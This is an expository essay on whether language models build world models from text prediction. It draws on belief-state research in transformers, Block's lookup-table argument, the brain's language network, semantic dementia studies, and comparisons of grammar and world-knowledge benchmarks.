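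When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would take a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed the idea, since people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

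Terry Winograd, who wrote the blocks program SHRDLU, published a similar example about pronouns in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If we change "feared" to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar stays the same. If the demonstrators are all women, a French translator has to write *ils* in the first version and *elles* in the second.

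Current language models correctly translate Bar-Hillel's sentence, which he claimed "no existing or imaginable program" could handle. Years ago, language models also scored above 90% on a test made of sentences like Winograd's. Nobody wrote them an encyclopedia, so they picked up whatever they use in training. But this doesn't show that they represent how big things are. Bar-Hillel's sentence is famous and appears in many texts along with the answer. Word associations are also enough to solve some of the pronoun sentences. If lions eat zebras because "they" are predators, a model only needs to have learned that "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras". The examples show that interpreting some sentences depends on facts about the world, but they don't show how a system has to store those facts, or whether enough word associations would do.

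### What lower prediction error rewards

Ilya Sutskever has argued that predicting text requires knowledge of the world, as Bar-Hillel argued translation does. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that predicting the next token well "means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He accepted that language models learn statistics, but pointed out that these are statistics of what people write, which depends on their thoughts, their feelings and what happens to them. In his view, a network that compresses the patterns in people's writing has to capture something about these causes.

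The training procedure gives this some support. Each time the network predicts a token, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss has two parts:

average loss = *H*(*q*) + *D*(*q* ‖ *p*)

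Here *q* stands for the true probabilities of the text. *H*(*q*) is the randomness of the text itself, which no predictor can remove. *D*(*q* ‖ *p*) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and it reaches zero only when they match. To match them, the network has to use everything in the text so far that bears on what comes next. If John's box is in a playpen, the next sentence might have him climbing over the bars, and a network that gives a high probability to a sentence about ink instead will have a higher loss.

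Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that texts are full of actions and their consequences, although nobody designed next-token prediction to teach how the world changes. The same training objective rewards a model for predicting what an action leads to, as in "She dropped the glass, and it", and for guessing which action led to a known result, as in "There were shards all over the floor because she had".

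Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, a web page might list products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. Its author can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and write down 8,633. A network that reads 8,633 and has to predict what follows must find the factors, which takes much more work than multiplying them when the numbers are large. Similarly, researchers write the results section of a scientific paper by recording what happened, while the network has to predict it. The network also does better if it can predict the mistakes people make in their writing. Yudkowsky concludes that training can reward more intelligence than the people who wrote the text had.

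He also says that GPT obviously won't learn to factor large numbers, and this shows a gap in the argument. Training would reward a network that could factor them, but a network of practical size may not be able to, and training may not find one that can. One reviewer of the essay made the related point that we can infer little from the lowest possible loss about the loss a particular system will reach. So the argument from prediction shows what would be useful to a predictor, but we need further evidence to find out what a real one has learned.

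Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* answers the common objection that a system which "only predicts the next word" can't have a model of anything. It compares language models with the theory of predictive coding in neuroscience, which holds that the brain builds a model of its surroundings by constantly predicting its next sensory input. The theory may be wrong about brains, and brains receive far more than text. But if it is at least coherent, predicting the next item in a sequence is compatible with having a world model.

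### A machine that stores every conversation

Perhaps a system could predict text without modelling anything, by storing all the answers. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes such a machine, which has to hold a typed conversation for an hour without being recognised as a machine. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. To give the replies some consistency, the programmers might imagine what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

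To use the machine, someone types a sentence, *A*. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with *A*, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, *B*. When the person types *C*, the machine looks for conversations that begin with *A*, *B*, *C*, and prints the fourth sentence of one of those. It can always reply sensibly, but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it prints a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

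Li and colleagues use a similar example to explain why their definition of a world model depends on a network's internal workings as well as its accuracy. A program could easily predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, since there are only 255,168 possible games, but they think it would be unhelpful to say that the program had a model of the game.

Language has too many possible sentences for a model to memorize them all. A typical language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of one sentence. Almost all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens on average could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10²⁰ strings. Training text of 30 trillion tokens contains at most 3 × 10¹³ of them, or about one in three million. A network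 with a trillion parameters couldn't store the rest even if someone supplied them. When such a network continues a new sentence sensibly, it must therefore be using something more general than a list of memorized strings.

Block considered this objection. He cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed for the sake of argument that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that his machine only needs to be logically possible. He was arguing against philosophers who define intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition.

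Block's reply answers his opponents, but it makes his machine irrelevant to systems that people can build. He also suggested reducing the storage by limiting the vocabulary to 850 words, storing the conversations as a branching tree so that shared openings appear only once, or adding a few conversational tricks to a smaller collection. He admitted that these savings only delay the combinatorial explosion, because the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence". The lookup table therefore shows that language competence without a world model is logically possible, but there are too many possible conversations for anyone to achieve it by storing them all.

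### Does compression have to produce a world model?

A system that has to cover a huge number of texts with far fewer stored numbers must use regularities in them. Sometimes the most compact way to do this is to model the world, as with the octopus's map of walking times. If the island has 1,000 named places, storing a time for every pair takes 499,500 numbers. A map takes only 2,000 numbers, two for each place's coordinates, plus a rule for turning distances into times. It also covers pairs that nobody has written about, because all the walking times depend on the island's layout.

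Other facts have no such common cause. If the islanders also write about who lives in each place, a network can do little except memorise the names. A simple rule may also be good enough. If people mostly write about short walks, "Places on the same beach are ten minutes apart" would be right most of the time, and it takes almost no space to store.

Whether compression leads to a world model therefore depends on how much of the text such a model would explain and on what simpler rules could do instead. Much of the regularity in text is grammar, which a network can exploit without modeling what the text describes. Small networks trained on simple children's stories already write fluent English, and some researchers attribute the play of Othello-trained networks to many separate heuristics. The counting argument rules out a list, but it doesn't show whether a network has a world model or a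 large collection of shortcuts.

### What an ideal predictor has to keep track of

A mathematical version of the prediction argument is more precise about what a predictor needs. It treats text as the output of a source that moves between states the reader can't see. A simple example has two states, A and B. The source produces *x* with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.2 in state B, and otherwise produces *y*. After each symbol, it switches states with probability 0.1.

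At the start, a reader gives A and B even odds. Then an *x* appears. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the source was in A when it produced the *x* is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The source may have switched since then, so the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The probability that the next symbol is another *x* is therefore 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644.

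The reader repeats these steps after every symbol:

| Text so far | Probability of A for the next symbol | Probability that the next symbol is *x* |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x* | 0.74 | 0.644 |
| *xx* | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| *xy* | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| *yx* | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The number in the middle column is the reader's belief state. It sums up everything in the text so far that helps predict later symbols, so a reader who keeps it can forget the text. A count of each symbol would not be enough, because recent symbols are better evidence about the current state. The texts *xy* and *yx*, for example, contain the same symbols but lead to different predictions. The reader also never becomes certain. However long a run of *x*'s the reader sees, the probability of A for the next symbol stays below 0.88, because the source might have just switched.

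An ideal predictor therefore has to know the rules of the source and work out from the text which state the source is likely to be in. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether trained transformers do this. They used a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For this source, the points for all possible texts form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer to predict the symbols, then looked for a linear map from its 64 activations to the belief states. The map they found reproduced the fractal. The pattern became clearer as training went on, and it remained when they fitted the map on a fifth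 of the data and checked it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the belief states among the texts.

This picture is weaker evidence for a world model than it looks. For this particular source, the belief state can be recovered from the next-symbol probabilities, which the network has to output anyway. Such a model wouldn't be emergent by the standards of Li and colleagues.

A source called Random–Random–XOR gives better evidence. It produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then repeats. For a reader who knows the source's position in the cycle, the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but the reader will need it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues worked out the source's 36 belief states and found that the distances between them closely matched the distances between the corresponding activations in the network,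 with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. Differences in next-symbol probabilities accounted for the activation distances much less well, with an *R*² of 0.31. The activations contained information that would matter only later, although training scored the network one symbol at a time. The complete structure appeared only when the researchers combined activations from all the layers.

Shai and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so their results don't meet the causal condition for a world model. They also mention a transformer whose parameters the researcher Rick Goldstein chose by hand. It predicts the Random–Random–XOR source perfectly but has no linear representation of the belief states, so perfect prediction doesn't require one. Trained networks seem to develop one anyway, and the theory of optimal prediction alone doesn't explain why.

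### How transformers approximate the ideal

The reader of the two-state source updates a belief one symbol at a time, each update building on the last. A transformer's attention layers can't do this because they process all the positions in a text at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* that attention carries out a simplified version. It starts from the belief a reader would have before seeing any text, and each earlier symbol then adds a correction that doesn't depend on the other symbols. The further back the symbol is, the smaller its correction.

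For the two-state source, this method raises the probability of A by 0.24 for an *x* that has just appeared, 0.192 for one a step earlier, and 0.154 for one two steps earlier. After a single *x* it gives 0.74, which is correct. After two it gives 0.93, when the correct figure is 0.84. After three it gives 1.09, which isn't a possible probability. A later step has to correct these errors. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the activations after the attention step formed a different fractal from the ideal one, and that the next part of the network turned it into something close to the ideal. They could predict the attention pattern and the shape of both fractals from the equations, so their work explains how the network computes a belief, as well as showing that the belief can be read from the activations.

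Real text depends on many hidden things, such as the topic, the speaker and the time of day in a story. The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to track. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five hidden sources, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream of 432 different tokens. Nothing in the tokens showed that there were five sources. A network that tracked all the combinations would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each source separately would need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 10, even when it was large enough for 242. In another experiment, they linked the sources so that tracking them separately made the predictions worse. Early in training, the network still tracked them separately, and only later added dimensions to recover the lost accuracy.

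This suggests that networks tend to divide a complicated source into its parts, which would make readable world models easier to find inside them. It also shows that a network may temporarily represent the source as simpler than it is.

### From toy sources to natural text

These sources have a handful of states, and nobody knows the hidden states behind English. To get around this, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to ordinary writing. Google's language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The hidden variable was the direction in use. After each token, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new network with 110 million parameters on the documents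 and tested whether a linear probe could identify the current direction from the network's activations.

The probe was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and could compute Gemma's probabilities. The new network had therefore learned to track much of a variable that no reader would notice. But a control network did almost as well on the same documents, at about 52%, even though the variable in its training text could jump to any of the other seven directions instead of only to a neighbour. Most of the tracking must therefore come from detecting the traces that each direction leaves in the text, and only a little from having learned which directions tend to follow which. The network's activations gave clearer evidence that it had learned the ring. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each direction and tried to arrange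 the eight averages in a circle, the true order fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control networks, it fitted no better than most. Jerpelea did no interventions, so it is unclear whether the network uses the ring.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched the larger model Gemma-2-9B for belief states that nobody had planted. If a group of features encodes a belief about several hidden states, their activations should fill out a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, and the position inside the shape should predict the next token better than any single feature can. Levinson found 13 groups with such a shape. Five of them passed at least one version of the prediction test, while none of three randomly assembled groups did. Only one of the five also responded convincingly when Levinson pushed the model towards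 a corner of its shape, and its margin over the random groups was small. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

That one group seems to distinguish writing in the first, second and third person. The others seem to track features such as how formal a text is, how complex its sentences are and whether a word is a noun or a function word like "the". These are plausible hidden states of a text, but they are properties of the language, not of the world it describes. The theory doesn't distinguish between the two, because an ideal predictor keeps track of whatever generates the text. For many texts, the author's style may be more useful for predicting the next word than the position of an object in the scene.

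### Where the argument stops

Even an ideal predictor doesn't need to distinguish states of the world that lead to the same text. Suppose state A of the two-state source is really two states, A₁ and A₂, which produce the same symbols with the same probabilities and switch to B equally often. No one could tell from any amount of text which one the source is in, and knowing wouldn't improve any prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden sources can produce the same stream of symbols, and they expect networks to learn the smallest one. A network could therefore predict perfectly with a model that leaves out anything about the world that never affects what people write.

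In practice, people write about almost everything they care about, so this leaves plenty to model. The bigger problem is that the theory describes an ideal predictor, and training stops well short of that. Shai, Marzen and colleagues say more work is needed on what happens to belief states when a network isn't optimal. They add that an exact belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress it. The theory doesn't yet predict which information would be lost.

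The sort of knowledge that Bar-Hillel had in mind may be the first to go. He admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on such knowledge, and that having it raises the probability of the right token from 0.5 to 0.99. This reduces the loss on that token by almost a full bit, but the average loss by only 0.0001 bits per token. If the network's loss is 3 bits per token, that is an improvement of about one part in 30,000, and training will usually make larger reductions elsewhere first.

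The calculation overstates the problem, because knowledge rarely helps with just one kind of sentence. A network with a general grasp of how big things are would also do better on texts about packing suitcases, parking cars and swallowing pills, and the improvements would add up. Very long training can also capture small reductions in loss. But where knowledge is isolated, a network can come very close to the lowest possible loss without it, and its text will look fluent until a question requires that knowledge.

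### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes cite a 1970 theorem from cybernetics as proof that any successful system must contain a model of its surroundings. In "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", Roger Conant and Ross Ashby describe a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. Conant and Ashby showed that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state in the same way. They call this regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states.

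The theorem seems to support Sutskever's argument if we think of a language model as regulating its own prediction error. Li and colleagues took some inspiration from it, but they don't think it is useful for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in practice. It applies only to a regulator that is both optimal and as simple as possible, and trained networks are neither. It also lets the regulator respond directly to the state of the system, whereas a language model has to infer the state from text alone, which is the hard part. A more recent theorem about agents that can reach many different goals has different premises, but it doesn't cover systems that only predict.

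The conclusion is also much weaker than the title suggests. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 20 degrees responds the same way at 12 degrees as at 15, so its "model" of the room distinguishes only warm from cold. Conant and Ashby's definition also places no condition on how a regulator produces its responses, so Block's machine would count as a model of the conversation if it always gave the same reply to the same conversation.

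## The case that language and world knowledge can come apart

Language in people seems to draw on several skills, though the arguments so far mostly treat it as one. Mahowald and colleagues base their distinction between formal and functional competence on neuroscience, which suggests that people use different brain systems to build and parse sentences than to think about what the sentences describe. If these abilities can also be separate in machines, a system could master grammar with very little knowledge of the world.

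Mahowald and colleagues think that people overlook the distinction between language and thought because fluent speech normally comes from someone who can think. Some people therefore credit a fluent program with intelligence, as users of the 1960s chatbot Eliza did. Others see a language model fail at arithmetic or common sense and conclude that it is a poor model of language. Mahowald and colleagues reply that the brain areas that process sentences can't do arithmetic either.

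### The language network

Those areas form the language network, which lies in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, describe how neuroscientists find it. The neuroscientists scan a volunteer's brain activity while presenting sentences and then lists of made-up words, and look for areas that respond more to the sentences. Areas that recognise letters respond equally to both, so the comparison excludes them. Researchers prefer to do this separately for each volunteer because the network's exact position varies, and averaging across brains would blur the network with neighbouring areas.

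They can then test what else activates the network. It responds when people listen, read, speak or sign, and it is similar across languages. It doesn't respond when they do arithmetic, reason logically, listen to music or work out what somebody else believes. It doesn't respond to computer code either, although code has a vocabulary and grammar. Pictures and silent films activate it, but much more weakly than language does.

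The network also responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to "Sally went to the park to walk her dog". In *What does it mean to understand language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2025) conclude that the network doesn't check sentences against what a person knows about the world. They consider this useful, because people couldn't learn from a sentence that owls have no eyeballs if the network could handle only familiar ideas. However, the network could still process the two sentences differently, since different patterns of activity can add up to the same total.

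Some neuroscientists dispute this account of the network. According to Hanna and colleagues, Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough object that it relies too heavily on scans showing which areas respond to what, while Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question whether formal and functional language use can be separated at all. The objection about scans has some merit, because a scanner averages activity over seconds, but people interpret each word of a sentence in a fraction of a second. A scan could therefore miss brief exchanges between the language network and the rest of the brain. Evidence from patients with brain damage doesn't have this weakness.

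### Losing language and losing the world

People with global aphasia, often caused by a stroke, can neither produce nor understand more than a handful of words. Mahowald and colleagues report that some of them can still play chess, do sums, reason about causes and effects, and handle complicated social situations. These people evidently still have a model of the world, so having one doesn't depend on being able to use language.

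This doesn't tell us whether language depends on a world model. Knowledge of the world could survive the loss of language even if language needs that knowledge. To find out, we have to check whether people who have lost their knowledge of the world can still talk.

The closest cases to language without world knowledge are people with semantic dementia, also called the semantic variant of primary progressive aphasia. The front parts of their temporal lobes waste away, and they gradually forget what things are. According to *An update on semantic dementia*, they can repeat words such as "violin" and "caterpillar" but have no idea what they mean. They lose knowledge of the objects as well as the names. Meteyard and Patterson's *The relation between content and structure in language production* describes patients who, when copying a drawing from memory, leave out a camel's hump or give a duck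 four legs. Patients also have trouble using a corkscrew or matching an object to the sound it makes. Specific knowledge goes first, so a patient may still know that something is an animal after forgetting what distinguishes a dog from a bird.

Grammar holds up well in people with semantic dementia. *Semantic dementia Brazilian study of nineteen cases* reports fluent speech and preserved syntax in all nineteen patients, all of whom did badly on nonverbal tests of knowledge. Breedin and Saffran (1999), in *Sentence processing in the face of semantic loss*, studied patient DM, who had lost a great deal of knowledge but could still tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and use grammar to work out who did what to whom. Rochon, Kavé and colleagues, in *Sentence comprehension in semantic dementia*, followed another patient for five years. Her knowledge declined severely, but her understanding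 of syntax stayed largely intact. A patient described by Kertesz, Davidson and McCabe could still hold a conversation in the eighth year of her illness.

Closer study of patients' speech gives a less clear result. Canu, Agosta and colleagues (2025), in *Connected Speech Alterations and Progression in Patients With Primary Progressive Aphasia Variants*, asked Italian speakers to describe a picture of a picnic. They compared 35 people with semantic dementia, 23 healthy people, and 40 people with the nonfluent variant of primary progressive aphasia, which mainly affects grammar and articulation.

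| Average per description | Healthy | Semantic dementia | Nonfluent variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 127 | 139 | 78 |
| Sentences | 15.0 | 15.5 | 9.3 |
| Subordinate clauses | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| Words per sentence | 7.8 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Nouns | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| Average frequency of the nouns in Italian | 84 | 242 | 95 |
| Grammatical errors | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

The people with semantic dementia produced as many sentences as the healthy speakers and about as many subordinate clauses. But their sentences were shorter and more often unfinished. They also made about twice as many grammatical errors, such as leaving out an article or using the wrong verb ending, though still only about four per hundred words. When Canu and colleagues retested 17 of the patients, usually within a year or so, their grammatical errors had become more frequent.

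Describing a picture is an easy test of grammar. Boschi, Catricalà and colleagues (2017) point out in *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders* that simple present-tense statements are usually enough. The task is a harder test of vocabulary than an interview, where people can more easily talk around a missing word.

Meteyard and Patterson also found errors in interviews about the past. Compared with eight healthy speakers, eight patients more often used the wrong content word or left one out, chose the wrong function word (such as "of" or "the"), and produced incoherent sentences. Most of the grammatical errors were subtle. Meteyard and Patterson attribute them to the loss of knowledge, which affects what a speaker sets out to say and which words come to mind. For example, a speaker may need to know exactly what "clean up" and "clean out" mean to pick the right preposition.

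Knowledge affects grammar in healthy people too. In one of Rochon and colleagues' tasks, knowledge of how many things were involved influenced whether the patient made the verb singular or plural, and it influenced healthy speakers in the same way. Pronunciation also depends partly on knowledge. People with semantic dementia often read "pint" aloud as if it rhymed with "hint", and when they repeat a string of words they no longer understand, they may swap sounds between the words, turning "mint, rug" into "rint, mug".

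Semantic dementia therefore shows that most of grammar can survive the loss of a great deal of knowledge about things, but not that people can speak without any model of the world. The Brazilian patients still remembered their own lives and had normal spatial skills, and Kertesz and colleagues' patient knew where she was and behaved appropriately with other people. All these patients learned to talk when their knowledge was intact, so we can't infer from their speech whether a system that never had such knowledge could learn to speak as they do.

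### Passing information out of the language system

If the language network doesn't contain much knowledge of the world, part of understanding must happen elsewhere in the brain. Casto and colleagues propose that the network produces only a shallow understanding of a sentence, based on how people use words. For deeper understanding, they propose, the brain has to export the result to other areas, which build models of the people, objects and places described. Take their example, "The man transfers the wet glue from one piece of wood to another." A reader can follow this sentence without wondering how he does it. A reader who imagines him scraping the glue off with a knife, or pressing the two pieces together, understands it more deeply.

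The best evidence comes from how people reason about other people's beliefs. An area near the back of the right temporal lobe responds strongly when people read a passage that requires them to work out what a character thinks, but not when a logically similar passage requires an inference about a physical representation, such as a photograph. The area responds even if nobody asks the readers a question, and it responds when people watch silent films about what characters are thinking. People therefore use this area to understand some texts, even though it isn't specialised for language.

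The evidence for other kinds of knowledge is weaker. Brain areas that people use to predict how objects will move respond more to written problems about physics than to ones about social situations. Preliminary results suggest that areas for recognising places respond to descriptions of places. Nobody knows whether the brain's face area responds when someone reads a detailed description of a face in a novel. Casto and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is strong for only a few systems and that some studies have found no export.

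They also say that researchers have no agreed way to measure how deeply someone has understood a text. Without one, the proposal is hard to refute. If a reader answers every question about a story while the other areas show no activity, a defender could say that the understanding was shallow. Activity in those areas doesn't guarantee understanding either, because a reader may try and fail to picture what a confusing passage describes.

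Casto and colleagues suspect that people often rely on shallow understanding alone, for instance when exchanging pleasantries with a receptionist. Their clearest example of a system with only shallow understanding is GPT-2. But they accept, as Sutskever does, that word patterns reflect a good deal about the world, and they leave open how much a machine could understand using those patterns alone.

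### Grammar comes early and knowledge comes late

Mahowald and colleagues argue that language models show a similar division. Models learned grammar well from next-word prediction alone, including rare constructions and agreement between distant words. They even chose the right verb form fairly reliably in nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair sleep". They were much less reliable at reasoning and getting facts right, and developers often had to improve these abilities with special training or external tools. In one test, models recognised the correct form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics" but had trouble inferring that if the syntax improves, the semantics does too.

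GPT-2's attempt to explain the meaning of life includes the sentence "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics". It is grammatical, but it is hard to say what it means.

Many of the failures that Mahowald and colleagues list are out of date. For example, GPT-3 did poorly at three-digit addition, but current models have no trouble with it. The order in which models gained these abilities still supports part of the researchers' case, since GPT-2 wrote grammatical English years before any language model was good at mathematics. But current models do well at both, so this order doesn't show that the two abilities remain separate inside them.

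Small models are a better test because they learn grammar before they learn much else. In 2023 Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li used larger models to write TinyStories, a collection of short stories containing only words that a three- or four-year-old would typically know. Networks with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write several paragraphs with almost perfect grammar. Grammar stopped improving at a smaller network size than consistency with the start of the story did.

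TinyStories shows that fluent writing doesn't require broad knowledge. However, its stories take place in a very simple world, which reduces both how much a writer needs to know and how much the network can learn. A network that writes sensibly about a girl who loses her ball might have a small world model that is sufficient for stories that simple.

The BabyLM competition limits the quantity of text instead. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear by age ten. One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of slightly different sentences, such as "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People score 89%, and the best entry in 2023 scored 86%.

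In a companion test called EWoK (Elements of World Knowledge), models also choose between two alternatives, but the correct choice depends on facts about space, objects and people. For instance, if a piano is in front of Ali and he turns left, the piano should then be on his right. The winner of the 2024 competition again scored about 86% on BLiMP but less than 60% on EWoK, where guessing also scores 50%. A model can therefore learn nearly as much grammar as an adult knows while doing little better than chance on basic facts about the world.

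This is probably the most direct evidence that machines can have language competence without much world knowledge. It doesn't show that they use separate mechanisms for the two. Knowledge that few sentences depend on, as in Bar-Hillel's toy box example, does less to improve a model's performance in training, so a single mechanism could learn grammar first and produce the same gap. A low score on EWoK could also mean that a model has some of the knowledge but doesn't use it when comparing these sentences.

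### Looking for a language network in language models

To find out whether the machinery is separate, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits, which are small sets of connections that are enough to do a given task. They studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". The researchers also give it a corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". They estimate how much each connection matters by asking how the model's preference for "are" would change if that connection carried its value from the corrupted sentence. They then keep the most important connections and give all the others their corrupted values. If the circuit is complete, the model should still prefer "are". They measure its success as

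*F* = (*m*_circuit − *m*_corrupted) / (*m*_full − *m*_corrupted),

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the right answer. If *m* is 0.8 for the full model, −0.6 for the fully corrupted one and 0.59 for the circuit, then *F* = 1.19 / 1.4 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that reached this score on each task. On average, the circuit for verb agreement contained only 0.71% of a model's connections.

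The study used five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal tasks included verb agreement, forming plurals of invented words, and completing "Roses are a type of". The functional tasks included naming capital cities, remembering which object is in which box, and choosing an end date for a war later than its start date.

If models had something like the brain's language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections with each other and few with the circuits for functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured overlap by dividing the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for a formal task paired with a functional one, so the grammar circuits shared few connections with the knowledge circuits but also few with each other. By comparison, the overlap was 0.43 for two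 nearly identical tasks, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country.

The separation was clearer when the researchers used the circuit for one task to do another. Formal circuits reached a median *F* of 0.11 on other formal tasks, and functional circuits reached 0.14 on other functional tasks. Between the two types, the medians were 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When the researchers grouped tasks by which circuits could do them, the five formal tasks clustered together. The grouping was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

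Hanna and colleagues think this second measure deserves weight because counting shared connections treats vital and marginal connections as equal. That seems right, but by this measure a typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of a model's performance on another formal task. The formal tasks therefore have something in common, but not anything like a single language system. They also involve choosing one word, which is much easier than writing a paragraph.

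Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had earlier reported finding a language network in language models using the neuroscientists' method. They picked out the neurons whose responses to sentences and to lists of made-up words differed most, and found that switching them off damaged the models' performance. Hanna and colleagues doubt this interpretation because a few neurons in these models have values up to 20 times larger than the others. The method is likely to select those neurons, and switching them off would damage almost any ability.

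### Giving the world model to another program

Engineers could also deliberately separate language from world knowledge. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) argues that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions in it. Mice and young children can do this without language. Tenenbaum would therefore start with a system that models the world and add language later, rather than train a network on text and hope that a world model emerges.

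Tenenbaum describes work by Lio Wong, Gabriel Grand, Alexander Lew and others in which a language model translates what someone says into a probabilistic program, code that describes possible states of the world and how likely each one is. A separate procedure then uses the program to work out what is probably true. Tenenbaum expects that a much smaller language model would be enough, because it has to translate but not reason.

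He supports his doubts about the usual approach with examples of uneven ability. OpenAI's o1 scored as high as the top 0.1% of American high-school students on a difficult mathematics contest but couldn't play tic-tac-toe successfully. A year later, GPT-5.2 got a perfect score on the same contest but less than 75% on a contest for third and fourth graders. These examples show that a model's reasoning can be uneven, but they are weak evidence on whether language is separate from knowledge, because both contests test more than language.

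The translation scheme is more relevant. If it works, another system can do most of the reasoning about a situation, but the language model still needs some knowledge of the world. To translate "Sam only just beat Priya at arm-wrestling", it has to produce code in which the two are about equally strong, not equally tall. That requires at least the knowledge that arm-wrestling has to do with strength.

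### Where word meaning belongs

The main difficulty for any attempt to separate language from knowledge is deciding where meaning belongs. Mahowald and colleagues count the meanings of words, and the way they combine in a sentence, as part of formal competence, because the language network responds to both. They count general knowledge about things as part of functional competence. Casto and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, admit that the boundary is "somewhat elusive, especially with respect to meaning".

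Hanna and colleagues count knowing that roses are flowers as language, and knowing that Paris is the capital of France as world knowledge. But someone who has learned what "rose" means has learned something about roses, so the first fact could just as well count as world knowledge. The circuits don't settle the matter. The rose task's circuit was closer in shared connections to those for tasks such as remembering what is in which box than to those for the other formal tasks, but the task grouped with grammar when tasks were compared by which circuits could do them.

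The same problem affects how we describe semantic dementia. If the meaning of "violin" is part of language, a patient who no longer knows it has lost some language, so semantic dementia is not a case of intact language without knowledge. If the meaning is part of world knowledge, the patient's language may be nearly intact, but only because we have defined language to exclude most of what words mean. Grammar can clearly be separated from world knowledge to a large extent. The evidence for separating vocabulary from world knowledge is much weaker, because patients tend to lose a word and their knowledge of the thing it names together.

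### Grammatical text and useful text

When people lose world knowledge, their language can keep its structure but often conveys less. Kavé, Leonard and colleagues, in *Structurally well-formed narrative production in the face of severe conceptual deterioration*, describe a woman with semantic dementia whose stories remained well structured. But patients tend to replace specific words with "thing", "stuff" and "place", and Hoffman et al. (2014), in *Broadly speaking*, found that as knowledge fades, patients increasingly use general words that suit many contexts and convey less. When Canu and colleagues had people describe a picnic scene, those with semantic dementia used about a third fewer nouns than healthy speakers, and the nouns they used were nearly three times as common.

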